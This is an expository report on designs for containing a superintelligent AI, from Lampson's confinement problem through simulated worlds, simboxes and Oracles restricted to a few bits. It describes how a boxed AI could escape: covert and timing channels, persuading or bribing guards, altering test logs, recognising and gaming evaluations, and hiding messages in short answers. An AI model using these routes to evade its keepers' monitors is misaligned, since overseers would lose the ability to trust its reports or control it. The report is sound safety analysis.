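# Designs for containing an artificial superintelligence, and where they leak

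## What it means to confine an AI

Confining an AI means running it behind barriers so that it can affect or inform the outside world only as its operators allow. Researchers also call this containment or boxing. Some barriers are physical, such as a locked room or a computer with no network connection. Others are programs that block certain operations, rules about who may talk to the system, or limits on how much it may tell them. The whole arrangement, including the people involved, is called the container or box, and a leak is any unauthorized flow of information or influence into or out of it.

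Work on AI confinement covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all. The case for confining either one usually begins with testing. A careful team would want to examine such a system at length before using it, but *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy, warns that examining a system at or above human level may itself be dangerous. The question of how to run an untrusted program is much older than this concern and comes from ordinary computer security.

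### The confinement problem of 1973

In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a user might run programs that somebody else had written and still owned. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked what such a program could do with the data its users gave it. He called the user's program the customer and the other program the service. For example, a customer might give private figures to a service that computes taxes, then receive a result and pay a bill, and the service's owner would get a copy of the bill. Access controls can keep the service away from files the customer has not offered, but they can't stop it from passing on the figures the customer did offer. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

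A leak of this kind is also hard to notice. A customer can complain about wrong results from a tax service, but a service that computes taxes correctly while passing the customer's data to its owner generally leaves no sign of the leak.

Lampson sorted possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file, a message to another process, or even the lock that marks a file as in use, since one program can set the lock and another can test it. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, above all the bill. A dishonest service could encode data in the amount charged, and a strict format for bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits but not eliminate it. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. For instance, a service can vary how heavily it uses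 the computer, and a program running at the same time can observe the changes in speed. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson proposed several rules to prevent these leaks. The confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. *Total isolation* is then enough, meaning that the program calls no other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk involves the supervisor, the core of the operating system. A looser rule, *transitivity*, lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor cannot run under confinement, so the customer has to trust it, and the rest of the scheme describes what a trustworthy supervisor would do. Under *masking*, the customer determines everything that the service puts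 into its legitimate and covert channels. The bill, for example, can work like an industrial purchase order. The seller publishes its prices, the customer works out the amount, and the seller may refuse the job. *Enforcement* then requires the supervisor to make the program's behavior match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations to hide its real workload. If that is too inefficient, a customer who can accept some leakage may instead settle for a cap on how much information the covert channels can carry.

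These rules still appear in writing about AI. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) lists total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement together as minimum requirements for confining an AI. In the original rules, transitivity replaces total isolation. The difference matters in practice because a program that may call nothing can do very little work.

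The scheme's weak point is that a supervisor deserves trust only if its designers have found and blocked every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own list of examples as complete only for the sake of argument. A colleague, A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, supplied the two subtlest, the file locks and the changes in speed, which suggests how much such a list depends on who draws it up. The difficulty remains fifty-three years later. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. The design treats the agent as fully hostile and passes every outside effect through a small, fixed set of channels, with the first assumption being that no other channels exist.

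### When the program is cleverer than its keepers

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a "leakproof" way of developing machines smarter than people. Yampolskiy's AI confinement problem is the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge of the confinement has approved the exchange. An AI that gets around this restriction has escaped, even if it has not copied itself to another computer or caused any harm. One unauthorized message is enough, and because the definition covers exchanges of information, the message may go in either direction.

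*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a mathematical definition of confinement. A contained machine must not leak classified information through the way it computes or through any output it produces. The paper notes that if the keepers lock the machine away completely, all information about the real world counts as classified, and the machine cannot help with any real problem. A useful container therefore has to let something through, and most of the designs differ over what that should be.

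Several assumptions of the 1973 analysis no longer hold when the confined program is a superintelligence instead of a dishonest tax program. The first is that the service's owner plants the leak in advance. A capable AI could devise one while running, by studying the machine it runs on. Its keepers would then have to list every possible channel, even though the AI would be better than they are at finding them.

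The receiver can also be different for an AI. A service that signals by varying the computer's speed needs an accomplice who is watching and knows the code. An AI's message could influence a keeper who believes it is only an answer to a question. The message could then cause harm through what the keeper does next, even if it reveals no secret.

Masking is the hardest of Lampson's rules to apply to a superintelligence. A customer can compute a bill from a price list, but keepers who could work out a superintelligence's answer in advance would have no reason to ask for it. Wrong results also stop being reliable evidence of bad service, because the keepers may be unable to tell that they are wrong. Lampson's fallback of capping the channel's capacity is still available, and Yampolskiy's protocol uses it by having the AI pick its answers from a short fixed list. But Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues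 in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting leaked information no longer limits the harm, because a program able to plan can use whatever capacity remains to leak the single most damaging fact.

Confinement matters only if the AI has some reason to get out. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to develop the same subgoals, such as preserving itself, improving itself and acquiring resources. Most designers rely on this "basic AI drives" thesis to explain why an AI would try to escape. An AI under test that pursued these subgoals would have reason to fake its results, copy itself onto other computers, and avoid attention until nobody could stop it.

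The thesis is contested, but the designers do not need it to be true. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses it as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem, because a container that could hold a superintelligence bent on world domination should also hold a milder one. Security engineers routinely reason this way, and it seems sound with respect to motives. But a threat model also needs an estimate of the AI's capabilities, which this reasoning does not provide. Barriers built for the worst imaginable AI also get in the way of everyday research.

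### What a container has to protect

People who call a container secure may mean any of three things. One is that the AI cannot act on the outside world, for instance by breaking into other computers. Another is that it cannot harm or steer people through what it tells them. The third, and the easiest to overlook, is that it cannot tamper with the tests and monitors its keepers use to judge it.

An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside, can provide one of these kinds of protection without providing another. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI on an isolated machine. The AI cannot copy itself across the internet, so the first kind of protection is fairly strong. But somebody reads what the AI writes, and the air gap does not make the text less persuasive. The AI could talk that person into carrying a file out of the building.

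Babcock and colleagues mainly consider laboratory testing, where physical disconnection is quite possible, but they still reject the air gap as a sufficient answer. It doesn't protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring systems, and it doesn't keep the AI from making lasting changes to the hardware. For example, the AI could alter the log that researchers use to decide whether it is safe to release. The researchers could then read the log, find nothing wrong, and connect the system to the network themselves, without the AI ever having breached the air gap.

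A tamper-proof recorder on a machine with an open internet connection would accurately record the AI's escape but do nothing to prevent it. Limiting answers to a few bits gives the AI little room to persuade anyone, but it does not protect the hardware the AI runs on. So a claim that a design "works" is hard to judge without knowing which of these jobs the design was meant to do.

Yampolskiy's definition only loosely fits the case of the altered log, because the log is an approved channel and the problem is its false contents. *The AGI Containment Problem* covers the case more directly, because it requires a container in which tests are reliable as well as safe.

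### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

Containment is a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do. The alternative, motivational control, shapes what the AI wants so that it would behave well even without barriers. Babcock and colleagues give two examples of motivational control. Value learning means building an AI that finds out what people value and acts to further it. Corrigibility means building one that helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AGI with both properties would not need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first attempt. Babcock and colleagues therefore see containment as a tool for development and testing, not as a long-term solution. Yampolskiy takes much the same view in *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general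 readers. He thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram showing which failures must combine to produce an accident, for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. The catastrophe requires six conditions, including the failure of containment and the failure of human attempts to give the AI safe goals. In the model, success at either is enough to prevent the catastrophe, but in practice the two failures are unlikely to be independent. An AI whose goals have gone wrong has a reason to attack its container, while one with harmless goals may never test it very hard. A container's record of holding well-behaved systems is therefore weak evidence that it would hold a hostile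 one.

An Oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, falls on the border between the two approaches. It has no robots to direct and no bank account, and it cannot run programs on other people's computers. Barrett and Baum class it as a form of confinement, which is accurate insofar as it restricts the AI's outputs. But an Oracle may still have preferences about what happens after someone reads its answer, and it could choose its words accordingly. Restricting the form of the output does not change those preferences, so some Oracle designs also try to remove the AI's stake in the effect of its answers, which is a matter of motivation.

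Researchers define these terms differently. Barrett and Baum use "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software. They use "containment" more broadly, for any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including the use of other AIs to restrain it. They also note that confinement does not necessarily increase safety, since some researchers think contact with the world could make certain AIs safer. Babcock and colleagues treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. This report follows that simpler convention and uses all three words for barriers that stop an AI from affecting the outside world or passing information to it, except as its keepers allow.

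### Where a design can leak

A container can leak through its hardware, its software, the AI's answers or the people involved. Hardware can leak because every computation has physical side effects. In his essay, Yampolskiy gives the example of a processor's cooling fan, which an AI could control to send a hidden signal. Chen and colleagues even list escapes that use undiscovered laws of physics. Engineers cannot design against those, but they show that a list of possible leaks can include only the kinds its designers know enough to identify.

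Software leaks are more familiar. The programs that isolate one computation from another have bugs, and they offer services, such as the file locks described in 1973, that can leak information even when they work as intended.

The AI's answers pose a different problem, because its keepers leave that channel open on purpose. An answer may hide a second message inside an innocent one, or it may just be persuasive. Closing the channel would prevent both, but the keepers could then no longer use the AI.

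People are another weak point in confinement. Chen and colleagues mention deception, friendship, blackmail and bribery as ways an AI might influence its guards, as well as intruders who break in from outside to free it. An operator who chats with the AI, or gives it a carelessly chosen set of documents, may also teach it a good deal about its container and the habits of those who run it. Only a few people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so it is feasible to screen and train them, but Babcock and colleagues observe that those few could then face extremely clever trickery.

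## Sealed simulated worlds and limits on what the AI knows

Chalmers proposed his "leakproof" idea in a 2009 talk and developed it the next year in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumes that designers will try to give an AI good values but will still want to check the result before giving it free access to the world. The check is dangerous if the AI has a robot body, because it could hurt people and would compete with them for space and energy. Chalmers therefore suggests building the first such AIs inside virtual worlds simulated on a computer.

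The AI can do as it likes in its own world but has no direct means of acting on ours. Its designers choose the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it opens a way out, which Chalmers calls a "red pill" after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation. The keepers then watch the AI in many environments, and might let it build cleverer successors there. If they like what they see, they gradually lower the barriers, beginning with limited communication. Otherwise, they can leave the AI in isolation. Chalmers hesitates to let them switch the simulation off, because that would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious. They could instead slow its clock while they work on other designs.

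*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on the talk, lists four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. In the paper, "no external input" becomes "minimize input", because the designers of a world inevitably put something of themselves into it.

The rule against red pills is harder to follow than it looks because the program that runs the simulated world has bugs, and an AI inside has no reason to distinguish them from the world's laws. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives the example of an AGI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have used bugs in the game to skip levels and run their own code. An AGI that explored the game thoroughly might do the same, then find bugs in the software around the game and end up running code on a real server without intending to escape.

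Simulating a whole physical world, including the brains of its inhabitants, would also take enormous computing power. A less demanding method, common in video games, runs the world as one process and the minds in it as another. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would then find no brain, and Chalmers expects them to become dualists, who hold that the mind is separate from matter. They would also find it hard to improve themselves, since their minds would run outside the world they can reach. Chalmers sees this as partly an advantage, because the keepers could study early systems without setting off a runaway increase in intelligence.

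### Why a leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless"

Chalmers then argues that no world of this kind can be truly leakproof. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Keepers get no use from an AI unless they observe it or its results.
2. Observation carries information out of the simulated world.
3. That information can influence the people who receive it.
4. Those people have the power to let the AI out.

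The keepers of an AI learn nothing from a simulation unless they see its results. Even if they want to know only whether the AI behaves well, they must look at the verdict.

Observation also carries information out, almost by definition, but the amount varies enormously. A person who watches the simulated world on a screen for a week receives billions of bits, while a person who reads only "pass" or "fail" receives one. Chalmers's ideal forbids both because it allows no leak at all. These two points show that a strictly leakproof world is impossible if anyone observes it and pointless otherwise, but they do not show that a world with a very small leak is unsafe.

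Chalmers's stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence which wants to escape "almost certainly will", depends on the claim that it can influence the people observing it. Anything people observe, even a weather map, influences them a little, but steering them toward a particular decision requires some knowledge of what would persuade them. An AI that can talk to its keepers can do this most easily, by describing the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while its keepers hesitate. An AI that cannot talk but has read human texts could model human psychology and then act within its own world in ways that would lead observers to release it.

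A leakproof simulated world must stop information from leaking in as well as out. Chalmers advises its designers to avoid communicating with the AI, give it no information about people, and remove both quirks of design and hints that anybody designed the world. He still doubts that this would be enough, because a superintelligence might find hints its designers had missed or, even without hints, plan for the possibility that it had designers. But his argument is much weaker against this kind of containment than against one that allows communication. He thinks a superintelligence that communicates with people *will* get out if it wants to, whereas one without any information about them *might* find a way.

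Keepers could also try to give up their power to release the AI, for example by building no mechanism for doing so. Chalmers would presumably reply that many of the benefits of such an AI come from giving it access to the world. He still considers a simulated world a useful approximation for the early stages, when AIs are at or somewhat above human level. He thinks it is not foolproof but almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

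### Monitors and nested worlds

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered virtual worlds for an Oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). In their version, a simple monitor ends the run if the AI seizes power inside the simulation. This addresses part of Chalmers's worry about influence, because a program that checks for one event has no sympathies to exploit, and the keepers can learn the outcome without watching the AI.

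The monitor works only if the AI shows its intentions inside the simulation. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation could behave well until it gets out. The remedy is to nest the simulated worlds, so an AI that breaks out of one finds itself in another and can never be sure it has reached the real one. It then has a reason to keep behaving well, even in the real world.

How strongly the possibility of being in a simulation deters an AI depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it gives probability *p* to being in a simulation, gains *G* if it seizes power in the real world, and loses *L* if the monitor ends the run. Seizing power looks worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so deterrence requires *p* to be at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the AI values control of the real world a thousand times as much as staying in operation, it has to be about 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation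 before it holds back, so a single clue that no simulation could plausibly contain would remove the deterrent.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also object that an Oracle can't answer social questions unless somebody tells it about people. They add that the simulated world would have to be detailed enough to deceive the Oracle, and people might be able to get their answers from such a detailed simulation without the Oracle's help. They conclude that the method is too uncertain to use without improvement.

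These objections are stronger for some questions than for others. Suppose engineers want to know how much pressure will push a liquid through a bent pipe. The simulated world needs pipes and liquids but no people, and the engineers don't have to reveal the properties of the real liquid. In simple cases, two flows through pipes of the same shape follow the same pattern if they share a Reynolds number, which is density times speed times width, divided by viscosity. The engineers can give the AI only this number, convert its answer back into real units, and check the result in a laboratory. The AI learns little beyond the shape of the pipe and the fact that someone is interested in pipes.

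Suppose a finance ministry asks the AI how a higher fuel tax would affect employment. The answer depends on what people earn and owe, how they travel, what they expect the government to do next, and how they react to losses. The AI would need much of the same information to manipulate them. The ministry could invent a country with fictional inhabitants, but the answer would apply to that country, not the real one. The more closely its inhabitants resemble real people, the more the AI learns about real people. If the resemblance is very close, the ministry can raise the tax in the simulation and see what happens, without asking the AI.

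The last objection is weaker when the purpose is testing. Keepers who put an AI in a simulated world to study its behavior want to learn about the AI, and they can't learn about it from a simulation of an economy. Testing is closer to what Chalmers had in mind, and it makes the AI's knowledge of its situation even more important.

### Deciding what the AI may know

In ordinary computer security, people usually know which information is secret. Babcock and colleagues point out that this is much less clear for a contained AGI, since almost anything might help it understand its barriers. They count personal details about the researchers as sensitive, along with books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware and software the AGI runs on. A more capable AGI could learn psychology from novels and infer facts about its environment from texts on physics or engineering.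 An AGI that can run experiments might learn such things without any texts.

Security engineers generally distrust "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Babcock and colleagues think it is more defensible for containing an AGI, because the researchers control everything the AGI learns from, whereas users of a public system can study it from outside.

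They describe three versions of information control, which differ in how much they burden the researchers. The light version is to avoid giving the AGI sensitive material, perhaps with the help of a content filter. Its weak point is that somebody may include such material by accident in a larger dataset. The medium version lets the AGI interact only with a virtual environment, or some other well-defined domain, that contains as few clues as possible about the outside. Babcock and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's system for playing Atari games was arguably already an example. (A virtual environment in this sense is different from a virtual machine, which imitates a computer in order to isolate software.)

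The heavy version places the AGI's own computations inside the virtual world, along with everything it sees and does. Its designers would have to prove that a full description of that world contains too little information for anyone to deduce anything significant about the outside. This is the closest engineering equivalent to Chalmers's ideal, and it rules out his less demanding design, in which minds run separately from the world they inhabit. Babcock and colleagues doubt that such a proof is tractable. Even if it were, it would cover only information going in, and the keepers would still have to look at the results.

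All three versions conflict with value learning. An AI cannot learn human preferences without information about them, and the same information would help it manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues hope that some subset of this information might be enough to develop value learning but not enough for manipulation, though they do not identify one. They expect value learning to make hiding information less effective, so containment will have to rely more on other barriers.

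The conflict is sharper for large language models, which learn from vast collections of human writing. Before anyone tests such a model, its training has typically covered psychology, computer security and AI research. Its developers can no longer keep information about people from it, though they can still withhold details of a particular test.

### How much an AI could infer from very little

Limiting the information an AI receives is worthwhile only if it keeps the AI ignorant. Babcock and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, disagree about whether it would. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data. George has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation.

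Yudkowsky makes his case in the short story *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth whose people are much cleverer on average than we are. One day they see stars change brightness, one star per second. The changes encode a grid of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive, and more grids follow every ten years. From these, scientists work out the physics of another universe and conclude that their own world is a simulation on a computer in that universe. The people later judge their simulators to be rather dim, pretend to be stupid themselves, and talk their way out. The escape takes half a billion years inside the simulation, which is three days for the simulators.

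The argument behind the story is that inference has limits, but very generous ones. One additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can at best single out one hypothesis among 2 to the power *n* equally likely ones. Three hundred perfectly informative bits would be enough to single out one hypothesis even if there were more hypotheses than atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky thinks human scientists come nowhere near this limit. In his best-known example, a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

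A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple video does not contain the necessary evidence. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. In the video, both apples fall at the same rate and not toward each other. Anyone who did not know about the Earth would find simpler explanations than gravity between masses, such as the ground pulling on everything or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship. Finding evidence for general relativity required precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending near the sun. More frames would not help much, since each adds less information than the one before.

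This reply relies on a strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim. An AI can consider a theory without believing it, and titotal admits that other readings are possible. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* takes the same side more generally, arguing that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn.

The part of titotal's reply most relevant to containment concerns simulations. The apple and the grass in the article's pictures are computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI in a simulated world has to consider any law that somebody could program, and it cannot recover laws that the programmers left out. Yudkowsky's own account supports this, since he grants that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

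To escape, a contained AI needs to suspect that it has keepers and learn something about them, but it does not need to know our physics. A simulated world is likely to contain evidence that the keepers exist and of what they are like, because programmers choose its size, simplify whatever they expect nobody to examine, and build in the tasks they care about. The keepers can therefore hide the laws of physics quite thoroughly and still reveal a good deal about themselves. Even so, the people in Yudkowsky's story escape only after the simulators begin talking to them and give them a network connection, both of which Chalmers's rules forbid in the early stages. Babcock and colleagues found some theoretical work on what an AI could infer from limited data, but not enough to answer practical questions.

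### Simboxes and tests that an AI recognizes

The most detailed design that relies on keeping the AI ignorant is the "simbox" (simulation sandbox), which Jacob Cannell proposed in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a simulated world for testing how capable AI designs are and how far they help others. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would resemble Minecraft or a photorealistic fantasy world. Agents grow up among other agents, face hardship, gain power, and either save the world or destroy it. Magic replaces technology so that the operators can see how agents handle dangerous inventions without teaching them any real engineering.

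The agents spend their whole lives in the simulation and lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. For risky agents, the keepers let out only a few bits of information, such as a final score, or none at all. Cannell does not expect such an agent to break out, however good its design, because capability depends on what an agent has had the chance to learn. Cannell's example is Einstein, who, if raised in a village in 400 BCE, would at best have become a Plato and more probably a farmer. Cannell concedes that a moderately superhuman AI that had absorbed much of the internet could be hard to contain this way, and advises against trying to do so.

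Cannell worries more about religion in the simulated world than about escape from it. An agent that believes life is a test, with a reward in the afterlife, has a selfish reason to behave well, and the people running the simulation could not tell whether it was acting from self-interest or concern for others. Inspecting its mind at every important decision might be impractical. The designers would therefore have to give the simulated world belief systems in which no god rewards altruism.

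The proposal follows Chalmers's rule against external input more closely than most, but it has gaps. A language model that generates the world has learned from human writing, so human ideas would enter with every description. Cannell also allows human players to guide the agents' early training. A larger problem is that the keepers test designs rather than the finished AI. They take a design that did well and train it again outside the box on real human knowledge, so the resulting system may learn things no simbox agent knew, including that people test AIs.

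*The AGI Containment Problem* predicts that an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property the test measures. A commenter in the online forum discussion *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* says a standard reason for doubting simulations is that the AI could infer it is in one and behave differently. The commenter still thinks it is hugely important to find some way of improving safety methods by trial and error.

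In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well real models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds and asked models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats, which is a bad sign for simulated worlds, where the AI acts as an agent throughout.

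A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the model recognized many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well once it had done so. When the researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition, misbehavior increased in some cases.

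## Answers limited to a few bits

People containing an AI trained on human writing have little control over what it knows, but they can still restrict how it replies. Several designs allow only low-bandwidth answers, chosen by the AI from a short fixed list.

### Safe questions

Yampolskiy grades containers by what they let the AI receive and send, from unrestricted communication to none, and recommends a level in between. He rejects open-ended questions because the AI could use a free-form answer to manipulate whoever reads it. In his protocol, the keepers ask only *safe questions*, and the AI chooses from a restricted set of answers.

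A safe question is one that a person could answer without help from a superintelligence. Yampolskiy's example is a scientist who has two possible cures for cancer and asks the AI which to try first. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are equally likely to work. Yampolskiy considers the question safe because both answers are equally likely to be right, a person could find the right one alone, and the answer fits into a single bit, which makes it hard to hide anything else in it. If the AI answers wrongly, humanity still gets the cure about three years later.

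A group of experts can also review each proposed question before the AI sees it. All supervision, maintenance and interaction go through unintelligent programs that have no option to release the AI. Yampolskiy believes the protocol is verifiably secure against information leaks, even if the AI has read a full description of it.

This claim is plausible for the answer itself. An AI that has studied every rule still has only two answers to choose from, so the protocol, unlike a simulated world, does not depend on keeping the AI ignorant. But other information may leave the container along with the answer. If the AI can choose the second within a minute at which its answer appears, the timing alone carries almost six bits, while the answer carries one. A crash or a refusal is in effect a third option. Lampson's rule of enforcement suggests that the keepers could hold every answer until a fixed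 time and record every failure as a "no". The unintelligent programs also have to be free of exploitable bugs.

Expert review seems less dependable. Experts can judge whether two answers look equally likely and whether people could find the right one. They have more trouble predicting the consequences of each answer, and a superintelligence may be much better at that than they are.

### How much a short answer can hide

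Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described an Oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's shorter companion to *Thinking Inside the Box*, predicts that such an Oracle would take considerably longer to manipulate its way out. The paper also warns that the risk of the Oracle passing on a secret message grows with the number of answers it gives and the number of options per answer.

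If each answer has *k* options and the keepers ask *n* questions, there are *k* to the power *n* possible sequences of answers, so a sequence can carry at most *n* log₂ *k* bits.

| Permitted answers | Questions | Possible sequences | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" or "no" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "yes" or "no" | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 31.7 |
| a probability from 0.000 to 0.999 | 10 | 10 to the power 30 | 99.7 |

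English carries roughly one bit per letter, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. Ten probabilities could therefore hold a message of about 100 letters, or some twenty words, if the receiver can decompress it with a good statistical model of English. A code that treats all 26 letters alike needs 4.7 bits per letter, so only 21 letters would fit.

How much a hidden message can hold depends on the total number of bits across all answers, so a richer answer is not always worse. A probability given to three figures carries about as much information as ten yes/no answers, and it may save the keepers from asking ten follow-up questions.

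These totals are also upper limits. If every question has one correct answer and the Oracle always gives it, the facts determine the whole sequence, so the Oracle can't use it to send a message. To do that, it has to answer some questions falsely, and somebody may notice. A "no" stands out when experts are 99% sure that the answer is "yes", but when they think the odds are even, a false answer is as credible as a true one. Yampolskiy's requirement of even odds therefore makes lies harder to spot, while his requirement that people could find the answer themselves lets the keepers catch some of them later.

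*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* turns the second point into a test. The keepers ask only questions they could solve given enough time, collect the answers, and then pick some at random to work out in full. They must pick after the Oracle has answered, because an Oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer only those honestly. If a thousand randomly chosen answers are all correct, the keepers can be about 95% confident that no more than roughly one in 300 of the Oracle's answers is false, however many it has given.

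Checking a sample of the Oracle's answers gives good evidence about its usual honesty but weak protection against a single well-timed lie. If one answer in a million is false, checking a thousand of them gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Checking is also quick only when the questions are easy. For questions like the one about the two cures, each check would take years.

A second test puts the same question to several different Oracles that cannot communicate, so a lie works only if they all tell the same lie. Limiting the answers undermines this test. A yes/no question has only one false answer, so any two Oracles that lie about it will agree.

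Keepers might also shuffle the answers. Suppose an Oracle answers twenty yes/no questions in a batch and hides a message in the order of its answers. If a program shuffles them before anyone reads them, readers learn only the number of yeses, which has 21 possible values and carries about 4.4 bits instead of 20. But a scientist asking about drugs needs to know which answer belongs to which drug. Once each answer is matched to its question, anyone with the original list of questions can restore the order. Shuffling may stop a keeper from noticing a pattern by accident, but it does not stop an accomplice who has the list.

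Shuffling the questions and erasing the Oracle's memory between them may help more. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an Oracle that can answer only yes/no questions and whose keepers reset it after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considered whether it could still smuggle out a dangerous message. After a reset, the Oracle does not remember what it has already sent. But each fresh copy is the same program, so it can expect the other copies to reason as it does and might arrive at the same plan without communicating with them. If the questions come in random order, with nothing to show their place in the series, a copy would find it harder to know which part of the message to send. Häggström concludes that smuggling may be possible in principle but that its success in practice is unclear. The outcome depends on how well the AI can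 hide that its answers are dishonest.

### What a single bit can decide

A limit on bits restricts how long a hidden message can be, but it doesn't restrict what happens when people act on the answer. The number of bits measures only how many options the AI chose from, and even two options can have very different consequences.

Suppose a government can afford to fund research on either drought-resistant crops or faster computer chips. Its advisers think the two programs are equally promising, so it asks an Oracle which to fund, and the Oracle picks the chips. The answer is one bit long, too short to hide a message. Ten years later, farmers still lose harvests to drought, and AI developers have cheaper hardware to run larger systems on. If the Oracle's goal was to increase the world's computing power, it achieved that by choosing one of the two permitted answers to an approved question.

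*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that a restricted Oracle can still push human development in certain directions through the content of its answers. Yampolskiy similarly told the Clearer Thinking podcast that it is "pretty easy to convert information into actions in the world".

The government was willing to fund either program, and a coin toss would have picked the chips half the time. The Oracle's influence raised that chance from one half to one. More generally, an answer with *k* options can make an outcome at most *k* times as likely as it would be if the keepers chose among the same options at random, because a random choice would pick the AI's preferred option one time in *k*. A single yes/no answer can therefore at most double the risk of a disaster compared with a coin toss.

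Whether that is reassuring depends on the options. A tiny risk is still tiny when doubled. But if one of the two programs might end in catastrophe, tossing a coin would be reckless, and consulting the Oracle could be twice as bad. Experts who review a question can usefully ask whether they would let a coin toss decide it. Their judgment depends on how well they know the options, and an Oracle may detect a danger that all of them have missed.

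The answer to the funding question also tends to make itself true. The question is meant to find out which program is more likely to succeed, but funding a program makes it more likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider questions like this the worst ones to ask an Oracle with a short list of answers. When an Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, the answer determines the outcome more than it describes it. In their example, an Oracle predicts that a stock will rise, and investors who hear this bid up the price. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this effect performativity and counts it among the fundamental problems with Oracles.

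A good question, such as whether a certain number is prime, has an answer that does not depend on whether anyone knows it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept questions whose best answer remains the best after people hear it, even if hearing it changes events somewhat. A forecast that one company will outperform its rivals might pass this test if the company is so far ahead that no announcement could change the ranking.

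For research projects, they propose that the keepers fund both the project the Oracle recommends and another chosen at random from the list, then judge how much better the recommended one did. This costs an extra grant and shows whether the advice was good by the keepers' own standards. It would not reveal a harmful side effect that takes longer to appear than the judging does, so in the chip example the keepers might still judge the recommended program a great success.

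### Steering events over many questions

According to a proof sketch from an online forum, even an Oracle limited to yes/no answers could eventually achieve its own goal. The Oracle would begin by answering correctly until people trusted it. At some point it would work out the best procedure for reaching its goal. Because a procedure is a finite set of instructions, it can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which the Oracle could spell out by answering questions like "is the first bit 1?". By this argument, an Oracle that was asked enough questions could get people to carry out the procedure without understanding the overall plan.

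The answers can spell out any string, but that does not prove much, because coin tosses can too. The danger depends on whether anybody reads the answers as instructions and follows them, and the keepers choose the questions. One reader of the sketch objected that people have no reason to ask for the bits of an unknown program, and that such requests seem easy to prevent.

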